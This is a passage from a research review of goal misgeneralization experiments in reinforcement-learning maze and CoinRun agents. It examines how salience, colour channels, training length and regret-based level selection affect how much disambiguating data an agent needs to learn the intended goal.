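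The result is less surprising given that a wider cheese region penalizes some proxies much more than others. A 5 × 5 region is 4% of the largest maze, which is 25 × 25 squares. Suppose we train a mouse with the cheese in that region. In most mazes the cheese isn't on the corner square, so a mouse that walks to that exact square and stops will often miss it. But a mouse that heads for the upper right area, and picks up any cheese it finds nearby, gets the cheese in almost every maze. It may waste a few steps, but with the discount factor of 0.999, a ten-step detour loses about 1% of the reward.

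So α depends on the proxy here. It is large for "go to the corner square" and almost zero for "go to the upper right area", and training longer on the same region wouldn't change this. A fully random maze can penalize both proxies, because the cheese might be in the lower right, where a mouse that waits in the upper right would get no reward. Making 2% of levels fully random therefore differs in kind from widening the region. Langosco and colleagues didn't mix fully random mazes into corner training, though Abdel Sadek and colleagues later did.

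The CoinRun agents trained on the last 20% of the level did not learn to run to the last fifth and then look for the coin, though the same reasoning seems to predict that they would. One possible reason is that CoinRun's camera follows the character, so a coin two steps ahead looks much the same early in the level as near the end, and a habit of going to nearby coins transfers easily. In the maze, the network sees the whole grid at once, so it can learn to respond to cheese in one part of the picture and not in another. The two studies also used different training algorithms, and neither tested the effect of the camera.

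### One network, two destinations

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) analyzed one of these maze networks, a 3.5-million-parameter model trained with cheese in the 5 × 5 region. They collected 5,239 mazes with the cheese outside that region and a *decision square*, where the mouse must choose between the route to the cheese and the route to the corner.

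The mouse got the cheese in 71.4% of them. So "location remains the proxy" is too crude a description of this network. In most mazes it reached cheese in places where training had never put any, and in others it ignored the cheese and went towards the corner. (In some mazes it went to neither.)

Its choice was fairly predictable. Three distances were enough to predict the outcome with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The mouse was less likely to get the cheese when

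- the cheese was further from the upper right corner in a straight line
- the walk from the decision square to the cheese was longer
- the cheese was further from the decision square in a straight line.

The distance from the corner mattered most for prediction. Without it, accuracy fell to 75.9%, while dropping either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point. The third distance's effect is surprising, because a mouse that maximized discounted reward would care about the number of steps to the cheese, not how close it looks. Mini and colleagues think this suggests that visual closeness triggers cheese-seeking. They are less confident about this effect because the two distances to the cheese are strongly correlated (0.886).

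They also tested networks trained with other region sizes, on about 550 mazes each. The networks trained with regions of size 1 and 2 did not go after cheese outside the 5 × 5 corner. For every size from 3 to 15, the mouse was less likely to go to cheese that was further from the corner. Location still had some influence at size 15, where the region covers 36% of the largest grid.

The network detected the cheese even though it was small in the image. The network receives the maze as an image of 64 × 64 pixels, so one square of the grid covers six or seven of the 4,096 pixels. Classifiers trained by Hermann and colleagues and by Wolff and Wolff tended to neglect small features. But about halfway through this network, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels out of 128 whose activity follows the cheese's position. A channel is a grid of numbers, one for each patch of the image. Setting a single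 number in one channel to 5.5, out of 32,768 numbers at that layer, often sent the mouse to the matching place in the maze.

They then swapped the activity of all 11 channels with activity from another maze. When the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, the most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the action changed in 11%. So the channels mostly, but not only, encode the cheese's location. Moving the real cheese affected the mouse more than editing the channels did, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese's location.

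The network also has something like a separate drive towards the corner. Mini and colleagues computed one set of changes to its activity that weakened cheese-seeking and another that strengthened corner-seeking, and both still worked when applied together. The intended feature, the cheese, was salient enough for the network to detect and act on. But training on a small region had not settled how far from the corner the cheese should still count. Settling that would take more disambiguating mazes, even if the cheese were huge.

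### The actor ran right and the critic watched the wall

The CoinRun agents might have learned to move right or to head for the tall wall at the end of the level, rather than to get the coin. It isn't obvious which, because both goals lead to the same behavior in training.

The agents have two outputs, which share most of the network. The *actor* chooses the next action, and the *critic* predicts how much reward is still to come. Training makes an action more likely if the outcome was better than the critic predicted. The critic is not used to choose actions after training.

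Langosco and colleagues tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. Its prediction was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also calculated which pixels most affected the prediction, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. The critic therefore seems to have used the wall as its proxy.

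To test the actor, the researchers made the end wall permeable. An agent aiming for the wall should stop there or come back after passing through. The agents reached the wall 114 times, and every time they went through it and kept moving right. In a typical episode, the critic's prediction peaked just before the agent reached the wall, so the agent was moving away from what the critic estimated was the best spot in the level. The researchers conclude that the actor and the critic have different inductive biases.

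The actor and critic probably learned different proxies because they produce different outputs. The actor outputs an action, and moving right is a good action at almost every step, whatever the screen shows, so its proxy is a very short rule that needs hardly any detection. The critic outputs a number that should rise as the reward gets closer, so it needs a visible marker of progress, and the wall is large and always next to the coin. If this is correct, simplicity explains the actor's proxy and salience explains the critic's. Making the wall fainter might then change what the critic learns while the actor still runs right.

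The critic's mistake may also affect how quickly randomly placed coins correct the actor. The character gets no immediate penalty for running past a coin. It reaches the wall, where the critic still predicts a reward, and stays there until time runs out. The prediction is clearly wrong only at that point. The algorithm passes the error signal back to earlier actions, but with this experiment's settings the signal shrinks by about 5% per step. An action 50 steps earlier gets about 7% of it, and one 500 steps earlier gets almost none.

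If the character accidentally bumps into a coin in the middle of a level, it gets a reward where the critic predicted little, which directly reinforces the last few actions before contact. This may partly explain why so few random levels were enough, although Langosco and colleagues didn't measure it.

### Is a place easier to learn than an object?

When training never separated the place from the object, the agents in both games learned the place. Langosco and colleagues say that in CoinRun, moving right appears to be easier for the agent to learn than getting the coin. But their agents are convolutional networks, which should make objects easy to learn. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters across the whole picture, so a detector that learns to recognise a coin in one spot works everywhere. An exact location has to come from later layers, which combine information from the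 whole picture.

The coin and the cheese are also at a disadvantage because they are small. In ordinary CoinRun training levels, the coin comes into view only near the end, while moving right helps from the first step. The agent is rewarded only once, when it touches the coin, and by then it has moved right many times, so all of those moves share the credit. The advantage of "right" may therefore have little to do with places, since an agent can follow a direction without working out where it is.

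The maze is a slightly better test of location, because walls often force the mouse to turn away from the corner to reach it. But the mouse could still be combining a general preference for up and right with its maze-solving skill. Mini and colleagues found that it often stopped short of the corner, which fits a vague preference for an area better than a precise target.

If agents behave like the language models that Lovering and colleagues tested, the small amount of data that CoinRun needed (α below 1%) is also evidence against a large gap in difficulty. It suggests that a coin is not very hard to learn about once it sometimes appears in other places. But this inference is shaky, because the thresholds for language models came from a different kind of training, and the maze agents needed a large region to improve.

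Comparing CoinRun with the maze doesn't answer the question either, because the games differ in their cameras and in the routes they allow, and the researchers mixed in fully random levels only in CoinRun. A separate maze test, with a yellow gem and a red line, removed position from the comparison, but it tested colour against shape instead.

None of these experiments varied salience independently, for instance by training agents with a bigger coin or a brighter piece of cheese. One experiment made the coin invisible, but only after training, when the change could no longer affect what the agent learned. Measuring how salience affects α\* would require training agents with several sizes of coin, using the same series of random-coin shares for each size and including some shares well below 2%.

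## Do agents prefer colour to shape, and what would change their preference?

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each maze. At test time, each maze held a yellow gem and a red line, so the agent could match the training object in colour or shape but not both. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the only route to the gem led through the line. In an earlier version of the test, from 2021, an agent trained to reach a yellow gem had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem, and it almost always went to the star.

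Nothing in the mazes indicated whether the reward depended on colour or shape, so α was zero, and the agent's apparent preference for colour in both results came entirely from its inductive biases and what it could see.

### Half of the lines were invisible

The game draws each maze at 512 × 512 pixels and then shrinks the picture for the network, so a square in the largest mazes is two or three pixels wide. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, checked 100 random levels and found that the shrinking erased the line in about half of them and the gem in only about a fifth. This unintentionally made the gem more salient than the line. The gem was also a slightly different yellow from the training line, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

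We can roughly estimate the effect of the vanishing lines by assuming that the two objects vanish independently and that an agent that can see only one object goes to it. Only the gem is then visible in 40% of mazes, and neither object is visible in 10%. An agent that always chose the line when it could see it would still reach the gem first about 45% of the time, an agent with no preference about 65%, and an agent that always chose the gem about 85% to 90%. The observed 89% therefore fits a strong preference for the gem, and the vanishing lines alone can't explain it. We can't tell from this figure whether the agent was responding to the gem's colour.

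### A thousand agents in a smaller maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the task to remove these differences. Every maze was 5 × 5 squares with no dead ends, so the agent could reach either object without crossing the other. They redrew the line and the gem in pure colours, with the red, green and blue channels each fully on or fully off. A training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor, down from 40 hours, and they trained more than 1,000 agents.

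They tested each agent on 1,000 new mazes and recorded how often it reached one object before the other. They also recorded how many steps it took, to check that it could still navigate. Trained agents needed about 4 steps on average and random agents about 96. To measure what a full preference would score, they put a yellow line and an invisible object in the maze. The agent stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time by accident, so a score of about 80% counts as full preference.

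The first 100 agents had learned to reach a yellow line and differed only in their training seeds. Most of them strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original test. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still went to the gem. This is odd if the agents were looking for yellow, because a green line is no more yellow than a red one.

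### Yellow is red plus green

The network receives a picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is fully on in the red and green grids and off in the blue one. A network can therefore find a yellow line using the red grid, the green grid or both, and nothing in training favours one of these over the others. On a black background, the objects look like this:

| Object | In the red channel | In the green channel |
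|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training goal) | a line | a line |
| Yellow gem | a gem | a gem |
| Red line | a line | nothing |
| Green line | nothing | a line |

Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, an agent that uses only the green channel goes to the gem because it cannot see the line, and an observer concludes that it prefers colour. If the choice is between the yellow gem and a green line, the same agent sees two equally bright objects. If it then picks the line, it must be responding to something like shape, and the observer concludes that it prefers shape.

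Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this explanation with 100 new agents trained on black backgrounds. Offered a red line and a green line, the agents split about evenly, and many had no strong preference, as one would expect if some use the red channel, some the green and some both. An agent's preference for the green line over the red one accounted for 56% of the variation between agents in how often they chose the yellow gem over the red line (R² = 0.56). Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a stronger relationship, and a few agents clearly did something else. One preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned about shape as well as colour.

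A feature's salience can also depend on the background, even when the background has nothing to do with either goal. Agents treated red and green lines quite differently against the game's usual textures, but the difference mostly disappeared against black backgrounds. The textures contain unequal amounts of red, green and blue, which probably makes the goal easier to pick out in some colour channels than in others.

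One result remains unexplained. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only one colour channel shows the goal, and expected no misgeneralization. Yet when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half went to each. Another test may offer a clue. These agents reached a red line before a green or blue one more than 80% of the time. That is above the rate that indicates full preference, so they may have been steering around the other line, perhaps because they treated it like a wall. Some agents may have avoided the yellow line for the same reason, since yellow contains green, but nobody has tested this.

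### Two agents from the same recipe

Within each group, agents differed only in their seed, which also determined the mazes they saw. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which shows up in all three colour channels, and gave each agent 11 different choices. A few behaved unlike any of the others. One strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well, and another did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue.

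Classifiers vary similarly. Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 15 copies of an image classifier from different seeds. The copies were almost equally accurate, but they differed in how often they matched a new object by shape instead of colour. On average they chose the shape match 63% of the time, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The average was 96% on a second set of test photographs, so the measured preference also depended heavily on the test.

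"Colour" and "shape" are the experimenter's categories, and the network may have learned something that matches neither, such as "bright in the green channel". This affects which examples will be useful for disambiguation. Suppose a designer wants the agent to seek lines and adds mazes with a red line and a yellow gem, rewarding only the line. These mazes penalise an agent that uses the green channel, because it goes to the gem. An agent that uses the red channel sees both objects and might already choose the line, in which case the mazes teach it nothing. An agent could also earn full reward in these mazes by learning to prefer whichever object has no green in it, which has little to do with shape.

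### Classifiers that could use any of four cues

Classifiers have shown a more consistent preference for colour. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on pictures of simple objects that varied in colour, scale, shape and orientation. In the training pictures, each of these four cues alone predicted the label perfectly. For example, the first class might be all small red squares and the second all medium-sized green triangles. The test pictures combined the cues in every possible way, which revealed the cue each network had used. With three classes, the predictions of a network that ignores a cue match that cue 33.3% of the time.

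Scimeca and colleagues trained three kinds of network ten times each: a fully connected network, a ResNet with 20 layers and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a series of patches. All three followed colour nearly 100% of the time. The fully connected network and the vision transformer ignored the other cues completely, while the ResNet also made some use of scale, then shape, then orientation. When the researchers left colour out, scale became the dominant cue.

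Their explanation has two parts. The first is that some cues need a more complex rule than others. To measure this, they looked for the smallest ResNet that could memorise the labels for each cue with less than 1% error, and counted its parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

| Cue | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Scale | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

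The order matches the ResNet's preferences. The second part is that simple rules take up more of the *parameter space*, the set of all possible settings of a network's parameters. According to earlier theoretical work that they draw on, the probability that randomly chosen parameters produce a function f is at most about

p(f) ≲ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

where K(f) is the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b are constants. If a function's description is longer by 1/a bits, this limit is half as high. Settings that classify by colour would then be far more common than settings that classify by orientation, and training would be more likely to end at one of them.

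Scimeca and colleagues checked this by taking networks that already relied on one cue, nudging their parameters in a random direction, and retraining them on the ambiguous pictures. Networks that relied on colour still did so after large nudges. Networks that relied on shape, scale or orientation drifted towards colour as the nudges grew, and orientation was the least stable. Shape was slightly more stable than scale, the reverse of the ResNet's preference. This evidence is indirect, because the distance a network can move without changing its behaviour is not the same as the share of parameter space that behaviour occupies, and training doesn't pick parameters at random. The explanation also predicts the order of preference but not how much disambiguating data is needed to overturn it.

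They also found that when ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label on photographs of faces, networks used ethnicity most and age least. But the three cues together could not explain the networks' perfect accuracy on matching faces, which suggests that the networks also used an unlabelled cue.

The classifiers agreed on colour while the maze agents split, likely in part because the classifiers had to tell three classes apart, so a network relying on colour needed to distinguish three colours. A maze agent only had to tell one object from the floor and the walls, which many different rules can do.

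### What a forced choice can measure

The gem-or-line test is a *cue-conflict* test, in which the experimenter makes two cues disagree and records which one the agent follows. Recent work on image classifiers questions what such tests measure. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) argues that a model may follow a cue because it is more salient, even if it is no more predictive. It instead removes texture, shape or colour from the images and measures how much accuracy falls. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) adds that a network may represent shape in its inner layers even when texture determines its answer. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives separate scores for a network's preference between two cues and its sensitivity to each.

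So the maze agents may be able to recognise a line even though they chose the gem 89% of the time. If their networks already represent shape, a few distinguishing mazes might be enough to make them use it. If not, they would have to learn to recognise lines first, which would presumably take more mazes. They would get the same score on the original test in either case.

### Some shapes are stronger than some colours

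In the newest agent study, Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. They fitted their agents' choices with a model that gives each colour and shape a strength. Training on a strong feature has a large effect on which objects the agent later goes to.

| Feature | Fitted strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
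| Black | 1.6 |

Three of the four shapes rank above every colour, but the diamond ranks below blue and red. An agent trained to reach a red cross later preferred crosses to red objects. An agent trained to reach a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black was the weakest feature, possibly because the maze walls were also black.

Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, which is a concern because the seed mattered so much in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments. Their red and blue each used a single channel, so Brown and Young's agents could not choose between channels, as agents can with yellow. Objects in their mazes were 16 pixels wide, which makes shape much easier to see than in the largest of Langosco and colleagues' mazes. But size can't fully explain the different results, because squares in Langosco and colleagues' 5 × 5 mazes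 were about 13 pixels wide.

### What shifted the preference

An agent's earlier training can change its preference. Brown and Young trained one agent to reach a red diamond and then a red cross. It developed a stronger preference for red, and a much weaker preference for crosses, than an agent trained only on the red cross. The first stage had already taught the agent to go to red things, so it had little need to learn about the cross. Across many such pairs of goals, swapping the order of the stages changed the result if the two goals shared a feature.

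The other words an agent learns also affect its preference. Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, trained an agent in a simulated room to follow one-word instructions by bumping into the right one of two objects. Some words named colours and others named shapes. They also taught it ambiguous words such as "dax", which always went with a black pencil and so could have meant the colour or the shape. They then tested whether the agent would choose a blue pencil or a black fork for "dax". After training with eight colour words and eight shape words, the agent favoured the object with the matching colour. When its other training words were 20 shape words and no colour words, it clearly preferred the matching shape.

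No training episode separated the two meanings of "dax", so evidence about other words had changed the agent's preference. Hill and colleagues suggest that the agent preferred colour in the balanced case because it gets colour directly from the pixels but has to learn to detect shape. They also think that ImageNet classifiers favour shape over colour because shape defines most ImageNet categories.

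Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, give the most direct comparison of the data needed. They trained small convolutional networks to name objects, then tested whether the networks grouped unfamiliar objects by the feature that had determined the names. When names followed shape, and colour and texture varied at random, the networks needed 48 pictures (six examples of each of eight categories) to pass the 70% mark. When names followed colour, they needed only 6. A network can recognise a colour from a single pixel, but it has to combine many pixels to recognise a shape.

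They also trained a fully connected network that received shape as a ready-made list of 20 binary numbers. It passed the mark with 12 examples. The rule was the same as for the 48 pictures but shape was much easier to detect, so salience seems to have affected the amount of data needed, though the two networks also differed in design. These example counts are not values of α\*, because colour didn't predict the name in the shape experiments and there was no proxy to overcome.

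### An experiment that would measure α\*

None of these agent studies varied the share of training mazes that separate colour from shape while leaving the rest ambiguous, so α\* for colour and shape is unmeasured. Langosco and colleagues suggested that more varied training environments might produce the intended behaviour, but they didn't test how much variety this would take. Brown and Young trained some additional agents with a second, unrewarded object in the maze, but it was in every maze of a training stage or in none, and the only penalty for touching it was the extra steps.

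The 5 × 5 maze would be a good place to measure it. Most training mazes would contain only a yellow line, as before. A small share would contain a yellow gem and a line of another colour. Touching either would end the episode, but only the line would give a reward. The experimenter would raise this share from zero in small steps, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did with their own distinguishing levels, and train many seeds at each step. Since an agent heading for the gem would touch the line first by accident perhaps 20% of the time, a 1% share would correspond to an α of about 0.8%.

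The lines in the mixed mazes should come in several colours, and the test should include a colour that never appeared in training. Otherwise an agent could pass the test by using a colour channel. The line and the gem should also cover the same number of pixels, so that size doesn't make one more salient.

A second set of runs would reverse the goals by rewarding the yellow object whatever its shape, with several shapes in the mixed mazes. Comparing the two values of α\* would show whether colour is easier for these agents to learn than shape, and by how much. Ten shares, two goals and 30 seeds would make 600 runs. These would take about 400 hours on one graphics processor at the speed Ramanauskas and Şimşek report, about as long as ten runs of the original maze task.

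If agents need far more mixed mazes to learn shape than to learn colour, a designer who cares about shape would have to provide the extra mazes. If both thresholds are tiny, the strong preference for the gem at α = 0 would be very weak evidence of how much data it takes to change an agent's goal.

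## What happens when only the proxy's salience is changed?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three maze games and varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, a kind of sweep that the colour and shape studies lack. In one of the games, they also made the proxy more or less prominent in the agent's input without changing the mazes or rewards. This is the nearest thing in reinforcement learning to a controlled test of whether salience changes α\*.

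### Mazes made of zeros and ones

All three games take place on a 13 × 13 grid in which each square has a 25% chance of being a wall. The agent receives a stack of grids of zeros and ones, called channels. One channel marks the walls, one marks the mouse, and one marks the cheese with a single 1 at its position. *jaxgmg*, a code library that contains the games, can also draw them in colour, but on a laptop the dish game runs about 150 times faster with zeros and ones.

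The agent is a convolutional network trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. It plays 256 mazes at a time for 128 steps, learns from the results and gets 256 new ones, so a run of 200 million steps covers about 1.6 million mazes. Ordinary training draws every maze at random from this mixture, so about 16,000 are distinguishing at α = 1% and about 160 at α = 0.01%. For comparison, the researchers also trained agents at α = 0 and α = 100%.

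In the first game, Cheese in the Corner, the proxy is the top-left corner. The second, Cheese on a Dish, is based on the gem-and-line maze of Langosco and colleagues. In most training mazes, the cheese sits on a dish somewhere in the maze, but in the distinguishing mazes, the cheese and dish are in separate places. Reaching either one ends the episode, but only the cheese earns a reward.

The third game, Keys and Chests, is based on the one in which Langosco and colleagues' agents went out of their way to get keys they couldn't use. Only opening a chest earns a reward, and each chest uses up one key. The proxy is to value keys for their own sake. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), Langosco and colleagues' agents trained with twice as many chests as keys, and the test reversed the ratio. Abdel Sadek and colleagues put 3 keys and 10 chests in the ordinary mazes, and 10 keys and 3 chests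 in the distinguishing ones.

### Where ordinary training stopped failing

The researchers tested every agent on 256 distinguishing mazes. In some mazes, walls completely block access to the cheese, so a perfect score is impossible and the fair upper limit is the score of agents trained only on distinguishing mazes.

| Game | Proxy | Training steps | Seeds | α at which ordinary training produced the intended goal |
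|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | top-left corner | 200 million | 8 | about 10% |
| Keys and Chests | collecting keys | 400 million | 5 | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | the dish | 200 million | 3 | about 1% |

With smaller shares, the agents could still find their way around and scored well on ordinary mazes. In the distinguishing mazes, though, they went to the corner or the dish, or carried more keys, so they had learned the wrong goal. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not enough in every case, since the corner and the keys needed several times as much.

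The change from proxy to intended goal was gradual. The researchers tested one agent from each training setup in the corner game on 122 copies of a single maze, with the cheese in a different square in each copy. Agents trained with a larger α found the cheese in more squares, but some still missed it in certain squares. The value of α\* therefore depends on how many missed squares one is willing to accept.

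### Why the three games can't be compared for salience

The dish had the lowest threshold of the three proxies, but it was probably the most conspicuous. In these runs, six identical channels marked the dish, one marked the cheese, and none marked the corner. If salience were the only difference between the games, the dish should have needed more counter-evidence than the corner, but it needed about a tenth as much.

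Following the proxy also loses more reward in some environments than in others. Reaching an empty dish ends the episode, so the mouse loses the whole reward. A mouse that reaches an empty corner can keep wandering and may still find the cheese. The discount factor is 0.999, so finding it 50 steps late reduces the reward by only about 5%. In Keys and Chests, a mouse that makes a 40-step detour for useless keys still opens its chests unless it runs out of time, and each chest is worth about 4% less.

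These differences matter because the average loss from following a proxy is α times the loss in each distinguishing maze. A 4% loss in 10% of mazes and a total loss in 0.4% of mazes put the same pressure on the agent to abandon the proxy. This effect alone could explain a tenfold gap between the games, regardless of what the agent finds easy to detect.

The games also differ in geometry. The corner is always in the same place, so the mouse can learn to go up and left without locating anything, whereas the dish moves from maze to maze. Keys and Chests has up to three rewards per episode and requires planning, because the best route depends on the order in which the mouse picks up keys and opens chests. When keys are scarce, the mouse should pick up every one, so the proxy is close to a necessary skill. Agents in Keys and Chests also trained for twice as many steps, with a bonus for varied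 behaviour ten times as large.

### From one dish channel to twenty-four

In the dish game, the researchers could change only salience. The cheese and the dish each occupy one square, can be on any square without a wall, and end the episode. They differ only in that the cheese gives a reward and the dish may appear in more channels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues marked the dish in 1, 3, 6, 12 or 24 identical channels and kept a single channel for the cheese. They trained agents at α = 0.03%, 0.1%, 0.3% and 1%, with three seeds for each combination. Extra copies of a channel contain no new information. They make the dish more salient without making the rule "go to the dish" simpler or changing how often it is correct.

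With one dish channel, ordinary training was somewhat robust even when α was small. Adding more dish channels made training significantly more likely to produce an agent that went to the dish. So training on the same mazes at the same α could produce an agent with either goal, depending on how many times the input repeated the proxy.

The researchers used six channels in their main runs to get a clearer case of goal misgeneralization, and they describe the effect of the extra channels in those runs as "a slight inductive bias". The main threshold for this game, about 1%, therefore depends partly on that choice. With six channels and 200 million steps, α\* was between 0.1% and 1%. Using a single channel lowered it to 0.03% or less, if "somewhat robust" is good enough to count.

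An agent can do fairly well in the one-channel game without any counter-evidence. At α = 0, the cheese channel and the single dish channel are identical in every training maze, so only the network's random starting weights can favour one over the other. Averaged over many seeds, such agents should reach the cheese first as often as the dish, which gives them up to about half of the available reward. The agents in the colour experiments that split evenly between red and green lines were in the same position. A moderate score at α = 0.03% may therefore come more from this symmetry than from the distinguishing mazes, and the channel experiment had no run at α = 0 for comparison.

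The experiment has other limits. It tested values of α only up to 1%, so if 24 channels push α\* above that, the results can show only that the agents failed. Three seeds are few, given how much agents trained the same way can differ. The cheese also stayed at one channel throughout, so the experiment varied only one side of relative salience. According to the compression account, the difficulty of the intended feature should matter more than the ease of the proxy. A follow-up could give the cheese several channels as well. If six channels for each object gave the same α\* as one for each, that would mean only relative salience matters. A lower α\* would mean that the absolute salience of the cheese matters too.

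This would take little compute. The ordinary-training part of the channel experiment took 60 runs of about 40 minutes each, or about 40 hours on one GPU.

The channel experiment avoids the circularity in the study by Brown and Young, who inferred salience from the agents' choices. The number of dish channels is known before training starts, so it can count as a cause of the agent's preference and not just a description of it.

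### Why copies act like amplification

Each unit in the network's first layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. If D channels all hold the same grid, their weights always multiply the same numbers, so the unit's response to the dish has a strength of

w₁ + w₂ + … + w_D

When the cheese is on the dish, the cheese channel holds the same grid as each of the D dish channels. If the weights start small and the network learns by plain gradient descent, each training step on such mazes changes all D + 1 weights by the same amount, so the response to the dish grows D times as fast as the response to the cheese.

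Hermann and colleagues made a proxy more available by multiplying its values by a factor a. This speeds up its growth by a factor of a², so D copies of a channel have the same effect as one channel amplified by a factor of √D. The table shows the effect on a linear model trained only on ambiguous mazes.

| Dish channels | Equivalent amplification | Share of the response due to the dish | Share due to the cheese |
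|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 75% | 25% |
| 6 | 2.4 | 86% | 14% |
| 12 | 3.5 | 92% | 8% |
| 24 | 4.9 | 96% | 4% |

By this calculation, the first few copies have most of the effect. Going from one channel to six lowers the cheese's share by 36 percentage points, and going from six to 24 lowers it by another 10.

The real agents had many more layers, and they learned with Adam, which evens out the steps for strong and weak signals. Adam doesn't cancel the dish's advantage here because each copy has its own weight and each weight takes a full-sized step, so the response to the dish still grows about D times as fast. Making a single channel brighter would give the dish a smaller advantage under Adam, so the channel experiment may overstate the effect of a larger or brighter object.

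Copying channels is an artificial way to make something conspicuous, but a mild version of it occurs in ordinary colour images. A white marker shows up in all three colour channels, so using one instead of a pure red marker in effect copies a channel twice.

### Longer training, and cheese near the corner

Training length also affects the threshold. The researchers extended ordinary training in the dish game with six dish channels from 200 million steps to 1,500 million. At α = 0.1%, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing after the first 200 million steps. At lower values of α, extra training brought diminishing returns. Even after 1,500 million steps, ordinary training did not match what most of the regret-based level-selection methods, described below, achieved in 200 million.

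For the same agent and dish, α\* can be above or below 0.1%, depending on when training stops. This fits the idea that longer training brings the agent closer to the best policy and so allows less loss from following the proxy.

The results also bear on whether the number or the share of distinguishing levels matters. At α = 0.1%, a run of 1,500 million steps contains about 12,000 distinguishing mazes, not far below the 16,000 in a run of 200 million steps at 1%. Both runs produced agents that went for the cheese. At α = 0.01%, 1,500 million steps contain only about 1,200 distinguishing mazes, fewer than the roughly 1,600 that the agents at 0.1% had met by 200 million steps, when they were still going to the dish. The failure at 0.01% is therefore consistent with agents needing a certain number of distinguishing mazes, and it does not prove that a small share can never work. The diminishing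 returns are evidence against the number alone mattering, though they could also mean that the run was too short.

Another experiment changed where the cheese went in the distinguishing mazes of the corner game. The researchers placed it within a square region around the top-left corner, rather than anywhere in the maze, and varied the region's width from 1 square to the full 13. They used the same four shares, from 0.03% to 1%. Ordinary training did badly at every width.

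This experiment can't show that the position of the cheese makes no difference. Ordinary training in the corner game fails at a 1% share even when the cheese can be anywhere, so restricting the cheese to a narrow region couldn't make the result noticeably worse. Testing the effect of the region would take shares of around 10%. The results of Langosco and colleagues, whose agents saw the cheese in a region around the corner in every maze, suggest that the region would matter.

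### Choosing levels by regret

Some training programs approximate the minimax regret objective by searching for mazes where the agent has high regret, instead of drawing mazes at random. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret only when the cheese is away from the corner, so these programs will favour distinguishing mazes even if nobody has specified the proxy.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two such methods. The first, prioritized level replay, keeps a store of 4,096 mazes with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them. The second, ACCEL, also makes edited copies of those mazes. In most cases, both methods raised the proportion of distinguishing mazes well above α. In the corner game, every version of these methods taught the mouse to go for the cheese at α = 1%, where ordinary training failed, and some versions worked at lower values of α. The methods took about twice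 as much computing time as ordinary training.

The best version was ACCEL with regret calculated exactly, by solving each maze to find the highest possible reward. It was robust in all three games at every α above zero, down to 0.001%. At that share, a run in the corner game draws only about 16 distinguishing mazes from the random mixture. The edits moved walls and the mouse's starting square but never the cheese, so the agent must have learned to seek cheese across the maze from edited copies with only about 16 cheese positions. A few distinct counterexamples can apparently have a large effect if training returns to them often enough, with some variation. This is close to the copying test proposed earlier, although the edited mazes were not exact copies. The result suggests that the share of training spent on distinguishing mazes matters more than the number of distinct ones.

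These methods still need a good estimate of regret and a way to obtain distinguishing mazes. At α = 0, ACCEL succeeded only when its edits could move the cheese out of the corner or change the numbers of keys and chests. Outside a toy game, nobody can calculate the best possible reward, so the practical version estimates regret using the best score the agent has ever achieved in that maze. In Keys and Chests, an agent rarely gets a high score by luck when there are only three chests, so the estimate misses the regret, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

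*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) finds that the problem is more general. Current regret approximations are not good enough to identify the hardest levels or to train a program that generates them, and these levels become harder to find as the environment gets larger.

Regret is also easy to confuse with low reward. A maze in which the mouse can't reach the cheese has zero reward but no regret, because the best possible reward there is also zero. When the program chose the mazes with the lowest reward instead, these impossible mazes filled around 80% of its store, and the agents learned almost nothing, even in ordinary mazes.

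In the dish experiment, the regret-based methods amplified the distinguishing mazes to about the same extent whether the dish had one channel or 24, and the agents' scores stayed about the same. This makes sense because regret measures lost reward, and a mouse that goes to an empty dish loses the same reward however many channels mark it. The researchers suggest that the number of channels doesn't stop the program from finding these mazes, though it may affect how the agent responds to them. On this reading, a more salient proxy still requires more counter-evidence, and the program supplies enough to make up the difference.

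## How does pretraining change the amount of counter-evidence a language model needs?

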